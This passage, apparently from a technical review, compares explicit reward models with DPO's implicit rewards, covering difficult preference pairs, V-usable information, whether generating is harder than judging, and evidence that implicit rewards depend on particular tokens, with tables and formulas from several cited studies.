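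MixDPO first runs DPO on the easier pairs, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the difficult ones, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. With a threshold of 0.5 rating points, 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs count as difficult. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% with MixDPO, compared with 9.4% with DPO and 8.9% with Selective DPO.

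The benefit wasn't consistent. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended answers, MixDPO's win rate for the same model was 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 points, which counts about half the dataset as difficult, reduced the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as the model's rate before preference training. At most, the experiments support fine-tuning on the pairs with the smallest rating differences.

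Pang and colleagues also report that DPO on difficult pairs does harm. The disagreement is about whether to discard these pairs. Fine-tuning on the chosen response can help because that response is a good answer, even if the rejected one is just as good. The model doesn't have to learn which response people prefer, so an improvement doesn't show whether it could have learned the comparison.

The two groups also got different results from discarding difficult pairs. For Mistral 7B, Gao and colleagues found that Selective DPO raised the win rate by 16.4 percentage points, while Pang and colleagues measured a gain of less than one point (4.7% to 5.5%). On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Pang and colleagues found that Selective DPO reduced the win rate from 20.3% to 1.1%. They used a different judge, GPT-4.1, and warn that some of the competing methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning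 rate. The judge or the settings could explain part of the difference, so it remains uncertain how much discarding difficult pairs helps.

### V-usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, offer a formal way to describe difficulty relative to a model. Let $V$ be a family of models, such as all versions of one language model that fine-tuning could produce. The usable information in an input $X$ about a label $Y$ is the amount by which seeing the input lowers the best expected loss in that family:

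$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any model in the family reaches with the input, and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest without it. For preference pairs, the input is the prompt with its two responses in random order, and the label shows which one the annotator preferred. The random order makes both labels equally likely, so the best prediction without the input gives each a probability of 1/2, and $H_V(Y) = \ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

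In the earlier example with a true margin of 1 on every pair, the lowest possible loss was 0.582 nats, so an unlimited family of models can improve on chance (0.693 nats) by 0.111 nats per pair. If the best model in a smaller family has an expected loss of 0.65, that family can improve on chance by only 0.043 nats. Of the 0.65 loss, 0.068 is due to the limits of the family and 0.582 is due to the labels.

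The measure also applies to single pairs. A preference pair's usable information is $\ln 2$ minus its loss under a model trained on other pairs. A higher validation loss in Gao and colleagues' work therefore means that the pair has less usable information for the family of implicit reward models. The table applies the measure to three invented pairs and two model sizes.

| Pair | Loss, small model | Loss, large model | Information, small model | Information, large model |
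|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle safety error in one answer, correct label | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Equally good answers, opinion evenly split | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clear difference, wrong label | 2.20 | 3.00 | −1.51 | −2.31 |

The small model gets no usable information from either the subtle pair or the evenly split one, so we can't distinguish the two pairs from its results alone. The larger model can use the information in the subtle pair. A better model does worse on the mislabeled pair because it assigns a higher probability to the response that the annotator should have chosen.

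Researchers can only estimate the lowest loss in a model family from the models they have trained. Overconfidence raises a model's loss and can make its usable information look negative, so comparisons between model sizes need well-calibrated models. Gao and colleagues measured win rates for three model sizes after training on different shares of the data. Comparing the losses of all three sizes on the same held-out pairs would show more directly which difficult pairs a larger model can learn.

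## Whether implicit rewards lag because generating is harder than judging

How much usable information a preference pair contains depends on the model family. Explicit and implicit reward models are different families even when they are built on the same language model, so a pair may be harder for one than for the other. Implicit rewards are less accurate on unseen pairs, and one common explanation is that an implicit reward model also generates responses. If writing good responses is harder than recognising them, a model that has to learn both should be worse at scoring.

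### How far implicit rewards lag

Lin and colleagues measured the lag in Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, on UltraFeedback and on Arena, a set of conversations in which users compared two chatbots. They then tested the models on held-out pairs from the training source and on five other datasets. The table shows the explicit-implicit difference in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

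| Language model | Training set | Held-out pairs, same source | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | −2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | −0.1 | 2.8 |

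On held-out pairs from the same source, the differences averaged almost zero, and the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the shifted sets, it led in all nine rows, by an average of 2.8 points, and won more than 90% of the comparisons.

The paper's abstract puts the implicit model's mean drop at 3 points and its maximum drop at 7, but the largest average drop in the table is 4.9. The closest match to 7 is a 6.9-point gap in a separate test on RewardBench, where Gemma 2B models trained on HH-RLHF scored 68.5% with an explicit reward and 61.6% with an implicit one.

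The abstract also says that both kinds of model fit the training data comparably. But the paper's tables report accuracy only on held-out pairs, so they don't show how closely either kind fitted its training pairs or how large its generalisation gap was.

Lin and colleagues trained the two kinds of model on different schedules because they searched for the best settings for each, using validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. The explicit models trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the DPO models trained for two epochs at $10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.03$. With these settings, Gemma 7B reached 81.4% as an explicit model and 80.5% with DPO. When both kinds trained for two epochs at $10^{-6}$, the scores were 81.2% and 80.5%, so the schedules explain little of this small difference. The search didn't cover the shifted test sets, where the schedules could matter more.

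In the separate tests of prompt shifts and response shifts, which used Gemma 2B, the explicit model did better under both.

After training on Arena, however, the implicit Gemma 2B model was about one point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also led on RewardBench, by 60.1% to 56.3% overall and by almost 12 points on the reasoning pairs.

Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO to see whether the lag affects language models trained with these rewards. They started with a Gemma 2B model that they had tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, they used a reward model to pick the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt, then trained the model further on those picks.

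On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.09% before the first round. After two rounds, it was 13.86% with the explicit reward and 11.13% with the implicit one. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the explicit model made better use of it. The paper gives no margins of error for these win rates.

### The argument from generation

An implicit reward rises only when the language model becomes more likely to write the response. If writing good responses is harder than recognising them, an implicit reward model should need more data, or a larger network, to reach the same accuracy as a model that only judges responses. Razin and colleagues trace this idea to two papers from 2024, *RLHF Workflow* and *D2PO*. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues develop it in more detail in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), mainly to explain why reinforcement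 learning tends to produce better language models than DPO.

They first prove that, under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning against the reward model produces the same policy as DPO. The proof assumes that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the language model's log-probabilities, that training finds the exact optimum, and that some further conditions hold. A difference in practice must come from a failure of these assumptions or from how networks learn from limited data.

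The harder part of the implicit model's task, on this account, is that it has to score each token before the response is complete. Take the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. If a policy is optimal for a reward $r$, its score for adding token $a$ to an unfinished response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \ln \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum is over every complete response that begins with $s$ and $a$. Suppose there are only four possible answers about how long cooked rice keeps, each with a made-up reward.

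| Answer | Reward | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | 2 | 69.6% |
| Two days | 1 | 25.6% |
| Two weeks | −1 | 3.5% |
| Three weeks | −2 | 1.3% |

An explicit reward model reads the whole answer "Three days" and gives it a reward of 2. The policy has to choose its first word without knowing the second. Its probability of starting with "Three" should be 71%, which depends on the rewards of all four answers. A response of several hundred tokens has too many possible continuations to enumerate.

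This doesn't yet show that implicit rewards need more data, because if both kinds of model can express the same rewards, they should need the same number of examples by a standard counting argument. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. An explicit model would then need fewer examples because the reward is simple, while an implicit model would have to learn the more complicated policy directly.

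### Experiments on summaries

To test these ideas, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared an explicit reward, an implicit reward without a reference model and the usual DPO reward. All three started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same training pairs. The explicit reward performed best on held-out pairs from the same source, followed by the reference-free implicit reward and then the DPO reward. The order was the same when they used the rewards to select the best of many sampled summaries.

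Subtracting the reference model's log-probability therefore accounts for only part of the lag in this experiment. The rest comes from replacing a single score for the whole response with a sum of token log-probabilities. This change makes the reward model a generator, but it also ties the reward to the particular tokens in a response, which Razin and colleagues consider the real cause of the lag. Because the change does both at once, this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

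Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was not clearly better. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is relatively simple. Small and large models could also perform alike because noisy labels limited both.

In most experiments, they first tuned a language model with DPO, then had an explicit reward model rank 25 new responses per prompt, and ran DPO again on the best and worst responses. This second round usually improved the summaries, though it used no new human labels. If the explicit reward model helped because judging was easier than generating, the benefit should disappear when the two are equally hard, so their main test used tasks where generating should be no harder than judging.

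One such task was writing two-word summaries, which requires hardly any planning ahead. The second round raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. The other task replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. To judge summaries by this measure, a model has to predict the reference summary, and if it can do that, it can simply write it. The second round brought no improvement on this task.

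Both results match the prediction, but neither rules out that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. A two-word summary has few tokens for an implicit reward to depend on. ROUGE-L measures exact word matches, so a model that relies on particular words may score only slightly lower. The tests also measured the quality of generated summaries, whereas Lin and colleagues found the lag in ranking accuracy.

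### Whether DPO needs a larger model

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (ICML 2025) states in its abstract that generating good answers is generally harder than telling them from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective well. The abstract gives no accuracies or model sizes.

The abstract also attributes the lag to the way DPO adjusts token probabilities when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. It reports that removing the log-softmax improves the implicit reward model. The log-softmax turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of the others. Without it, the reward is a sum of raw scores and no longer measures how likely the model is to write the response. Removing it would help if implicit rewards lag because the model has to generate as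 well as judge, but it would also help if the trade-off between tokens made learning inefficient, even on a task where generating is easy.

If lack of capacity were the main cause, implicit rewards should lag less in larger models. In Lin and colleagues' results, the average lag on shifted sets fell from 3.7 points for Gemma 2B to 1.4 for Gemma 7B. But it was 3.2 points for Mistral 7B, so size isn't the only factor, and two Gemma models are too few to show a trend.

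If the implicit model lacks capacity, it should also have a higher loss on its training pairs. Equal training accuracy wouldn't rule out a higher loss, because two models can rank every pair correctly with very different margins. The best test would compare the training losses of both kinds of model at several sizes, after training each until its loss stopped falling.

### Judging without generating

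A model doesn't have to write good answers in order to judge them, which weakens the argument from generation. In the example of the four answers about rice, suppose the policy starts with "Three" 50% of the time instead of 71%, but gets the probabilities of the second word right. It writes "Three days" less often than it should, but still ranks all four answers in the correct order.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt $x$. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if

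$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The left side is the tuned model's probability of writing a correct response. It is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's probability, and this factor doesn't depend on the prompt.

The proof constructs a suitable policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving those of incorrect responses unchanged, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling lowers all implicit rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so each correct response's reward is exactly $\delta$ higher than each incorrect one's.

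How much this improves generation depends on $\delta$ and $\beta$. The table assumes that the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts.

| $\beta$ | Margin $\delta$ | Factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ | Tuned model's chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 in 370 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 | 22,000 | 1 in 45 million |
| 0.03 | 1 | 300 trillion | 99.7% |

In the first two rows, the model judges every answer correctly but almost never writes a correct one. In the last row, which uses the value of $\beta$ from Lin and colleagues, the model judges every answer correctly and is also very good at writing correct ones. Any policy with that margin would be, because probabilities must add up to 1. To separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by $\delta$, a policy must raise the odds of a correct answer by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

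The theorem is more informative for long, difficult prompts. If the reference model's chance of success shrinks exponentially as prompts get longer, multiplying it by any fixed factor soon makes little difference. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of success falls no faster than an inverse power of the prompt length. They show that if the reference model isn't an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can be a verifier without being an efficient generator.

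A real reward model also has an easier task than the theorem's verifier. It only has to rank the pairs in a test set, not separate every correct response from every incorrect one, and any positive margin counts as a correct ranking. It may be able to do this without getting better at generation, because it can give probability to texts that never appear in the test pairs.

### The Hamiltonian cycle test

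Razin and colleagues tested this with the Hamiltonian cycle task. Each prompt describes a graph that contains at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and each response lists the graph's vertices in some order. The order in the chosen response forms such a cycle, and the order in the rejected response doesn't. Checking a list only requires looking up whether an edge connects each vertex to the next. Finding a cycle is much harder in general, and no efficient method works for every graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

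They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. Both ranked every training pair and at least 98% of held-out pairs correctly, with the implicit model slightly ahead on held-out pairs. The standard deviation across three runs was less than 0.8 points. But when they had the implicit model generate answers, it produced no correct cycles, even for graphs from its training set.

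So the implicit model had learned to judge these lists without learning to write them. This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two lists. The model can learn which one is a cycle while most of its probability stays on other text.

The test was limited to one small model and one artificial task with perfectly reliable labels. Both kinds of model scored so close to 100% that the test might have missed a moderate disadvantage in learning. Still, if implicit rewards lagged whenever generating is harder than judging, they should have lagged here.

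### What remains of the argument

The theorem and the experiment refute the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses in order to judge them, but they don't show that both kinds of reward are equally easy to learn. Theorem 1 proves that a suitable probability distribution exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that gradient descent will find it from a limited number of pairs.

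Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can reverse preferences when the language model can't express the true reward. In a talk on the same research, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, the speaker adds that there is no general way to predict whether a given preference dataset will lead to a good outcome. An implicit reward could therefore lag because the model can't express the true reward, even on tasks where judging doesn't require generating.

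Theorem 1 also does not address the number of training pairs, which is central to the argument of Swamy and colleagues. In 2025, Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which an explicit reward needs fewer examples than an implicit one, but Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on unusual reward models and on an estimation method designed for one particular reward. Whether ordinary language models show the same difference is an open question.

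There is some reason to doubt that implicit rewards lag mainly because they are harder to learn. A reward that is harder to learn should also be less accurate on held-out pairs from the training source. Swamy and colleagues found this for summaries, but Lin and colleagues found no average difference on such pairs and a consistent difference on shifted sets. Difficulty in learning also doesn't explain why implicit rewards are sometimes more accurate under a shift, as they were on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench after training on Arena.

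The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why DPO often produces worse language models than reinforcement learning does. A language model has to generate good responses, so the difficulty of generating them affects it directly. The model in the Hamiltonian cycle test, for example, would be useless for writing cycles, however accurate its implicit reward. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may explain differences between language models trained in these two ways, and object only to using it to explain differences in ranking accuracy.

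Swamy and colleagues predict that the two methods should converge with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the right policy without a simpler reward model. They tuned language models on different fractions of their summary data, either directly with DPO or on new responses ranked by an explicit reward model. The win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the reward model. They suggest that the full dataset is still far too small for the two methods to converge, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

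## How implicit rewards come to depend on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit reward models rank unseen pairs less accurately because their rewards depend on particular tokens. Training on one pair also changes the rewards of other responses. In an explicit model, the size of this change depends on how similarly the network represents the texts. In an implicit model, it also depends on which tokens the texts share, so training can lower the reward of a response that says the same thing as the chosen one in different words. The difficulty of writing doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because an implicit model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them.

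### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model takes one gradient step on a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The step also changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$, which may be to a different prompt. Razin and colleagues hold the network's hidden representations fixed to get simple formulas for this change. Training then adjusts only the linear head in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix in the implicit model. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns a hidden representation into probabilities for the next token.

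For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar y) = c\,\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the representation of a response together with its prompt, and $c$, which is always positive, is the learning rate times one minus the predicted probability of the label. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation aligns more closely with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The wording of $\bar y$ affects this change only through its representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the chosen response will usually gain reward too.

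The formula for the implicit model compares the responses token by token:

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar y) \approx c\,\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho^{+}_{kl}\,s^{+}_{kl} \;-\; \sum_{k,l}\rho^{-}_{kl}\,s^{-}_{kl}\Big)$$

The first sum pairs every token $k$ of $\bar y$ with every token $l$ of the chosen response, and the second does the same with the rejected response. The factor $s_{kl}$ is the inner product of the representations of the text before each of the two tokens. The coefficient $\rho_{kl}$ depends on the tokens themselves. If $a$ is the token in $\bar y$, $b$ the token in the training response, and $A$ and $B$ the texts before them, then

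$$\rho_{kl} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid B) - \pi(b \mid A) + \sum_{v}\pi(v \mid A)\,\pi(v \mid B)$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If they are the same, the coefficient is positive, and similar contexts raise the reward of $\bar y$ much as similar representations do in the explicit model. If they differ, the coefficient is likely to be negative when each token would also be probable in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms. In that case, the more similar the contexts are, the more reward the paraphrase loses.

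The two negative terms arise because, under the log-softmax, raising one token's probability takes probability from others. Without the log-softmax, only the first term would remain, and training on a pair would not change the reward of a paraphrase that shares no tokens with it.

### A toy case with two synonymous answers

Suppose a prompt asks whether cooked rice can safely be left on the counter overnight. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Yes". "Nope" and "Yeah" never appear as answers in the training data. We treat each answer as a single token. The table shows the probabilities the language model currently gives the four answers. These probabilities and the two-number representations are invented, and answers with similar meanings have nearby representations.

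| Answer | Probability | Representation | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.50 | (1, 0) | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Yes (rejected) | 0.20 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Nope | 0.10 | (0.8, 0.6) | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Yeah | 0.05 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | −0.3 |

The explicit reward changes are in units of $c$, and the implicit ones are in units of $c\beta^2$ times the squared length of the prompt's representation, so only the signs and the ratios within a column are meaningful. In the explicit model, "Nope" gains reward along with "No", and "Yeah" loses reward along with "Yes". But in the implicit model, "Nope" loses reward even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "No".

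The coefficient for "Nope" against "No" is $0 - 0.1 - 0.5 + 0.3 = -0.3$, where 0.3 is the sum of the squared probabilities. Against "Yes" it is $0 - 0.1 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 0$, so the difference is −0.3. For "Yeah", the coefficients are −0.25 and 0.05, and the difference is the same. Every answer that isn't in the training pair loses 0.3 in this step, regardless of the answer's meaning. If the model had given "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and "No" 0.2, each of these answers would have gained 0.3.

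The explicit reward model uses the representation that the network computes after processing the answer. The implicit reward model predicts each token from the representation of the text before it, so with a one-token answer it uses the representation of the prompt alone. The answer then affects the calculation only through its row of the unembedding matrix, and training on "No" doesn't change the row for "Nope".

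### Perfect training accuracy and chance on new tokens

Razin and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 2. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training response is one token long, and that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate then brings both models' training loss towards zero and their training accuracy to 100%. But on any test pair whose responses are both tokens that never appear as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% throughout training.

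The reward margin between two one-token answers to the same prompt depends only on how far training has changed their rows in the unembedding matrix, because the term that normalises the probabilities is the same for both answers and cancels. Each training pair changes only the rows of its own two responses, so the rows of unseen tokens keep their initial values and the margin between two unseen tokens stays at zero. The 50% accuracy therefore comes entirely from ties.

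The explicit model's accuracy depends on its representations. In the long run, gradient descent turns the linear head towards the max-margin separator, the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The theorem guarantees that the explicit model will eventually rank every test pair correctly that this vector does. In the toy case, the vector is (0.5, 0), which gives "Nope" a reward of 0.4 and "Yeah" a reward of −0.4. If the representations didn't reflect meaning, the guarantee would be of little use, and the explicit model could even do worse than chance.

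The assumptions of Theorem 2 are far from ordinary training. Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training data. Training also changes the whole network, including its representations, which adds architecture-dependent terms to the formulas. Even under similar conditions, implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same in training and testing, as Im and Li proved in a separate 2025 paper. Theorem 2 shows how a model can fit its training pairs perfectly and learn nothing about new wording, but not how often this happens in practice.

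### Agreement and disagreement in other words

An experiment by Razin and colleagues comes close to the theorem's conditions but trains the whole network. They took prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements with which a language model can agree or disagree. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". For testing, they wrote two new responses of each kind, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The training set had 80 prompts and the test set had 40. They used four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

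| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

New prompts caused no errors, but new wording made the implicit model wrong almost every time. The results were similar with learning rates from half to five times the original and with $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.1.

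An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, which guessing would also give. The implicit model had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was new. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the negative coefficients, which mean that widening the margin on the original responses can shrink it on the paraphrases.

The choice of sentences may also have contributed to the 2% accuracy. Both paraphrases that express agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four original responses that express disagreement. Training lowers the probability of "My" as the first word of an answer, which lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. Both paraphrases that express disagreement begin with "I", which no original response does. This would still be reliance on particular tokens, but the accuracy might have been closer to 50% with other sentences. The test has only four combinations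 of paraphrases, so the 2% is weak evidence of how often paraphrasing would reverse a preference in general.

The explicit model's success closely matches the theorem. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the language models' representations before any reward training. This separator ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others.

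### Results on UltraFeedback

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They set aside 200 test pairs and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses in wording as different as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 kept the original meaning, and a second language model flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly invalid. To test domain shifts, they used maths and code pairs from RewardBench and maths pairs from RewardMATH.

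| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% | 10.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 10.8 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 5.0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 2.9 |
| *Average, token-level shift* | 66.5% | 60.2% | 6.3 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | −22.4 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 0.1 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | −7.6 |
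| *Average, domain shift* | 62.1% | 72.0% | −9.9 |

Six language models with three runs each gave 18 comparisons per test set. The explicit model did better in all 18 on both the held-out pairs and the paraphrases. Under domain shift, the implicit model did better on average, mainly because of the maths pairs from RewardBench, where the explicit model did little better than guessing. This suggests that implicit rewards are not simply a worse way of learning preferences.

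The explicit models also separated the two responses more widely. Relative to the spread of each model's rewards, their average margin on held-out pairs was 1.01, compared with 0.81 for the implicit models. Razin and other colleagues had earlier proved that low reward variance slows reinforcement learning, so this difference could matter even where the accuracies are similar.

The table supports the token explanation less clearly than the averages do. Paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of both kinds of model by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation replaces nearly every word, but it lowered the implicit models' accuracy by only about 3 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the explicit models. The implicit models were closer to 50% to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall, but this doesn't explain why they did better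 on the translations than on the English paraphrases. Perhaps the translations kept more of the original length and structure.

Razin and colleagues explain the large difference on ordinary held-out pairs, 10.6 points, by treating these pairs as a mild token-level shift too. New responses from the same source resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. They argue that this unfamiliar wording lowers the implicit models' accuracy even when the test set hasn't been paraphrased. This is plausible, but the held-out pairs also differ from the training pairs in content, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone.

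### Results on RewardMATH

The maths experiment avoids this problem because both kinds of model did almost equally well on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues trained the same six language models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. On held-out pairs, the explicit models scored 97.1% and the implicit ones 97.2%. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8%, but the implicit ones fell to 51.5%.

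This is the largest difference in their experiments with real data. They classify the RewardBench pairs as a token-level shift for models trained on RewardMATH, because both sets consist of maths solutions. But the RewardBench pairs have different problems and a different way of producing right and wrong solutions, so more than the wording may have changed.

Comparison with the first experiment gives another reason for caution. On the same RewardBench maths pairs, implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7%, much better than those trained on maths. Explicit models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 51.3% after training on chat and 98.8% after training on maths. The 2,000 chat pairs are unlikely to have taught the implicit models more about maths than the 1,000 maths pairs did. More likely, the difference comes from features such as length or style, which may separate right solutions from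 wrong ones in this test set. The features a model picks up appear to depend on both its training data and whether it is implicit or explicit.

The models trained on maths, both explicit and implicit, did no better than chance on chat pairs, scoring between 43% and 49% on UltraFeedback and its paraphrased and translated versions. On code, the implicit models again did better, scoring 74.0% compared with 60.4% for the explicit models.

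### Intermediate tokens, the reference model and generative rewards

Explicit and implicit reward models also differ in ways unrelated to token identity. An explicit model uses only the final representation, which covers the whole response, while an implicit model also uses representations of unfinished text, which could be misleading. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model whose linear head is applied to the average of the representations at all positions in the response. They also trained an implicit model without a reference model, in case subtracting the reference log-probability was the problem.

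Neither change altered the pattern. Both explicit versions were more robust to token-level shifts than both implicit versions, and the implicit versions did as well or better under domain shifts. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' summary experiments, where a lag remained without the reference model. The test used only one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. The implicit version without a reference also dropped the factor $\beta$, which made the scale of the reward 100 times larger, so it changed two things at once. Razin and colleagues add that unfinished text could still cause errors in an implicit model on tasks where the last token reverses the meaning of a response.

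A third kind of reward model helps locate the cause. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes explicit and implicit rewards as discriminative, because both output only a number, and contrasts them with generative reward models, which can write text such as a rubric or a detailed check before giving a score. Razin and colleagues tested a simple generative reward model that writes no reasoning. They showed a language model a prompt and a response, asked whether the response was correct, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Training raised the probability of "Yes" after chosen responses and of "No" after rejected ones.

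Like the implicit model, the generative model uses the unembedding matrix and softmax rather than a separate linear head. But it reads the response as part of its input and predicts only the verdict, so the response tokens affect the reward mainly through the hidden representation, as in the explicit model. If reliance on response tokens causes the lag, the generative model should behave like the explicit one.

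| Training data | Test | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

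In most rows, the generative model is much closer to the explicit model, and it also ranked all the Persona paraphrases correctly. The lag therefore appears when the reward is the probability of the response's own tokens, not whenever a model uses next-token probabilities. This is good evidence for the token explanation, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the generative model's loss treats each response separately instead of comparing the two.

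### The disagreement over held-out pairs

Razin and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. No other group seems to have repeated the experiments. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis with a similar conclusion, that implicit rewards for the individual steps of a response fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. The paper attributes the poor generalisation to the high variance from dividing credit for one final outcome among many tokens, which is a different mechanism from dependence on particular words.

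The closest comparison is the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the later paper. They found almost no average difference on held-out pairs from the training source, whereas Razin and colleagues found a difference of 10.6 points on UltraFeedback. Part of the conflict arises because the 2024 result was an average over three training sets. On UltraFeedback alone, the explicit models in that study led by 1.7 points on average, which still leaves a large difference between the two studies.

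| UltraFeedback experiments | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | Six Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1B to 8B |
| Training pairs | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Epochs | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ explicit, $10^{-6}$ implicit | $10^{-6}$ for both |
| $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Training accuracy | Not reported | Above 99.3% for both |
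| Explicit-implicit difference, held-out | 1.7 points | 10.6 points |

The learning rate and $\beta$ probably explain little. Across the twelve combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and epochs that Lin and colleagues report for DPO on Gemma 7B, held-out accuracy ranged only from 78.1% to 80.5%. Razin and colleagues tried higher and lower values of both settings on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern each time.

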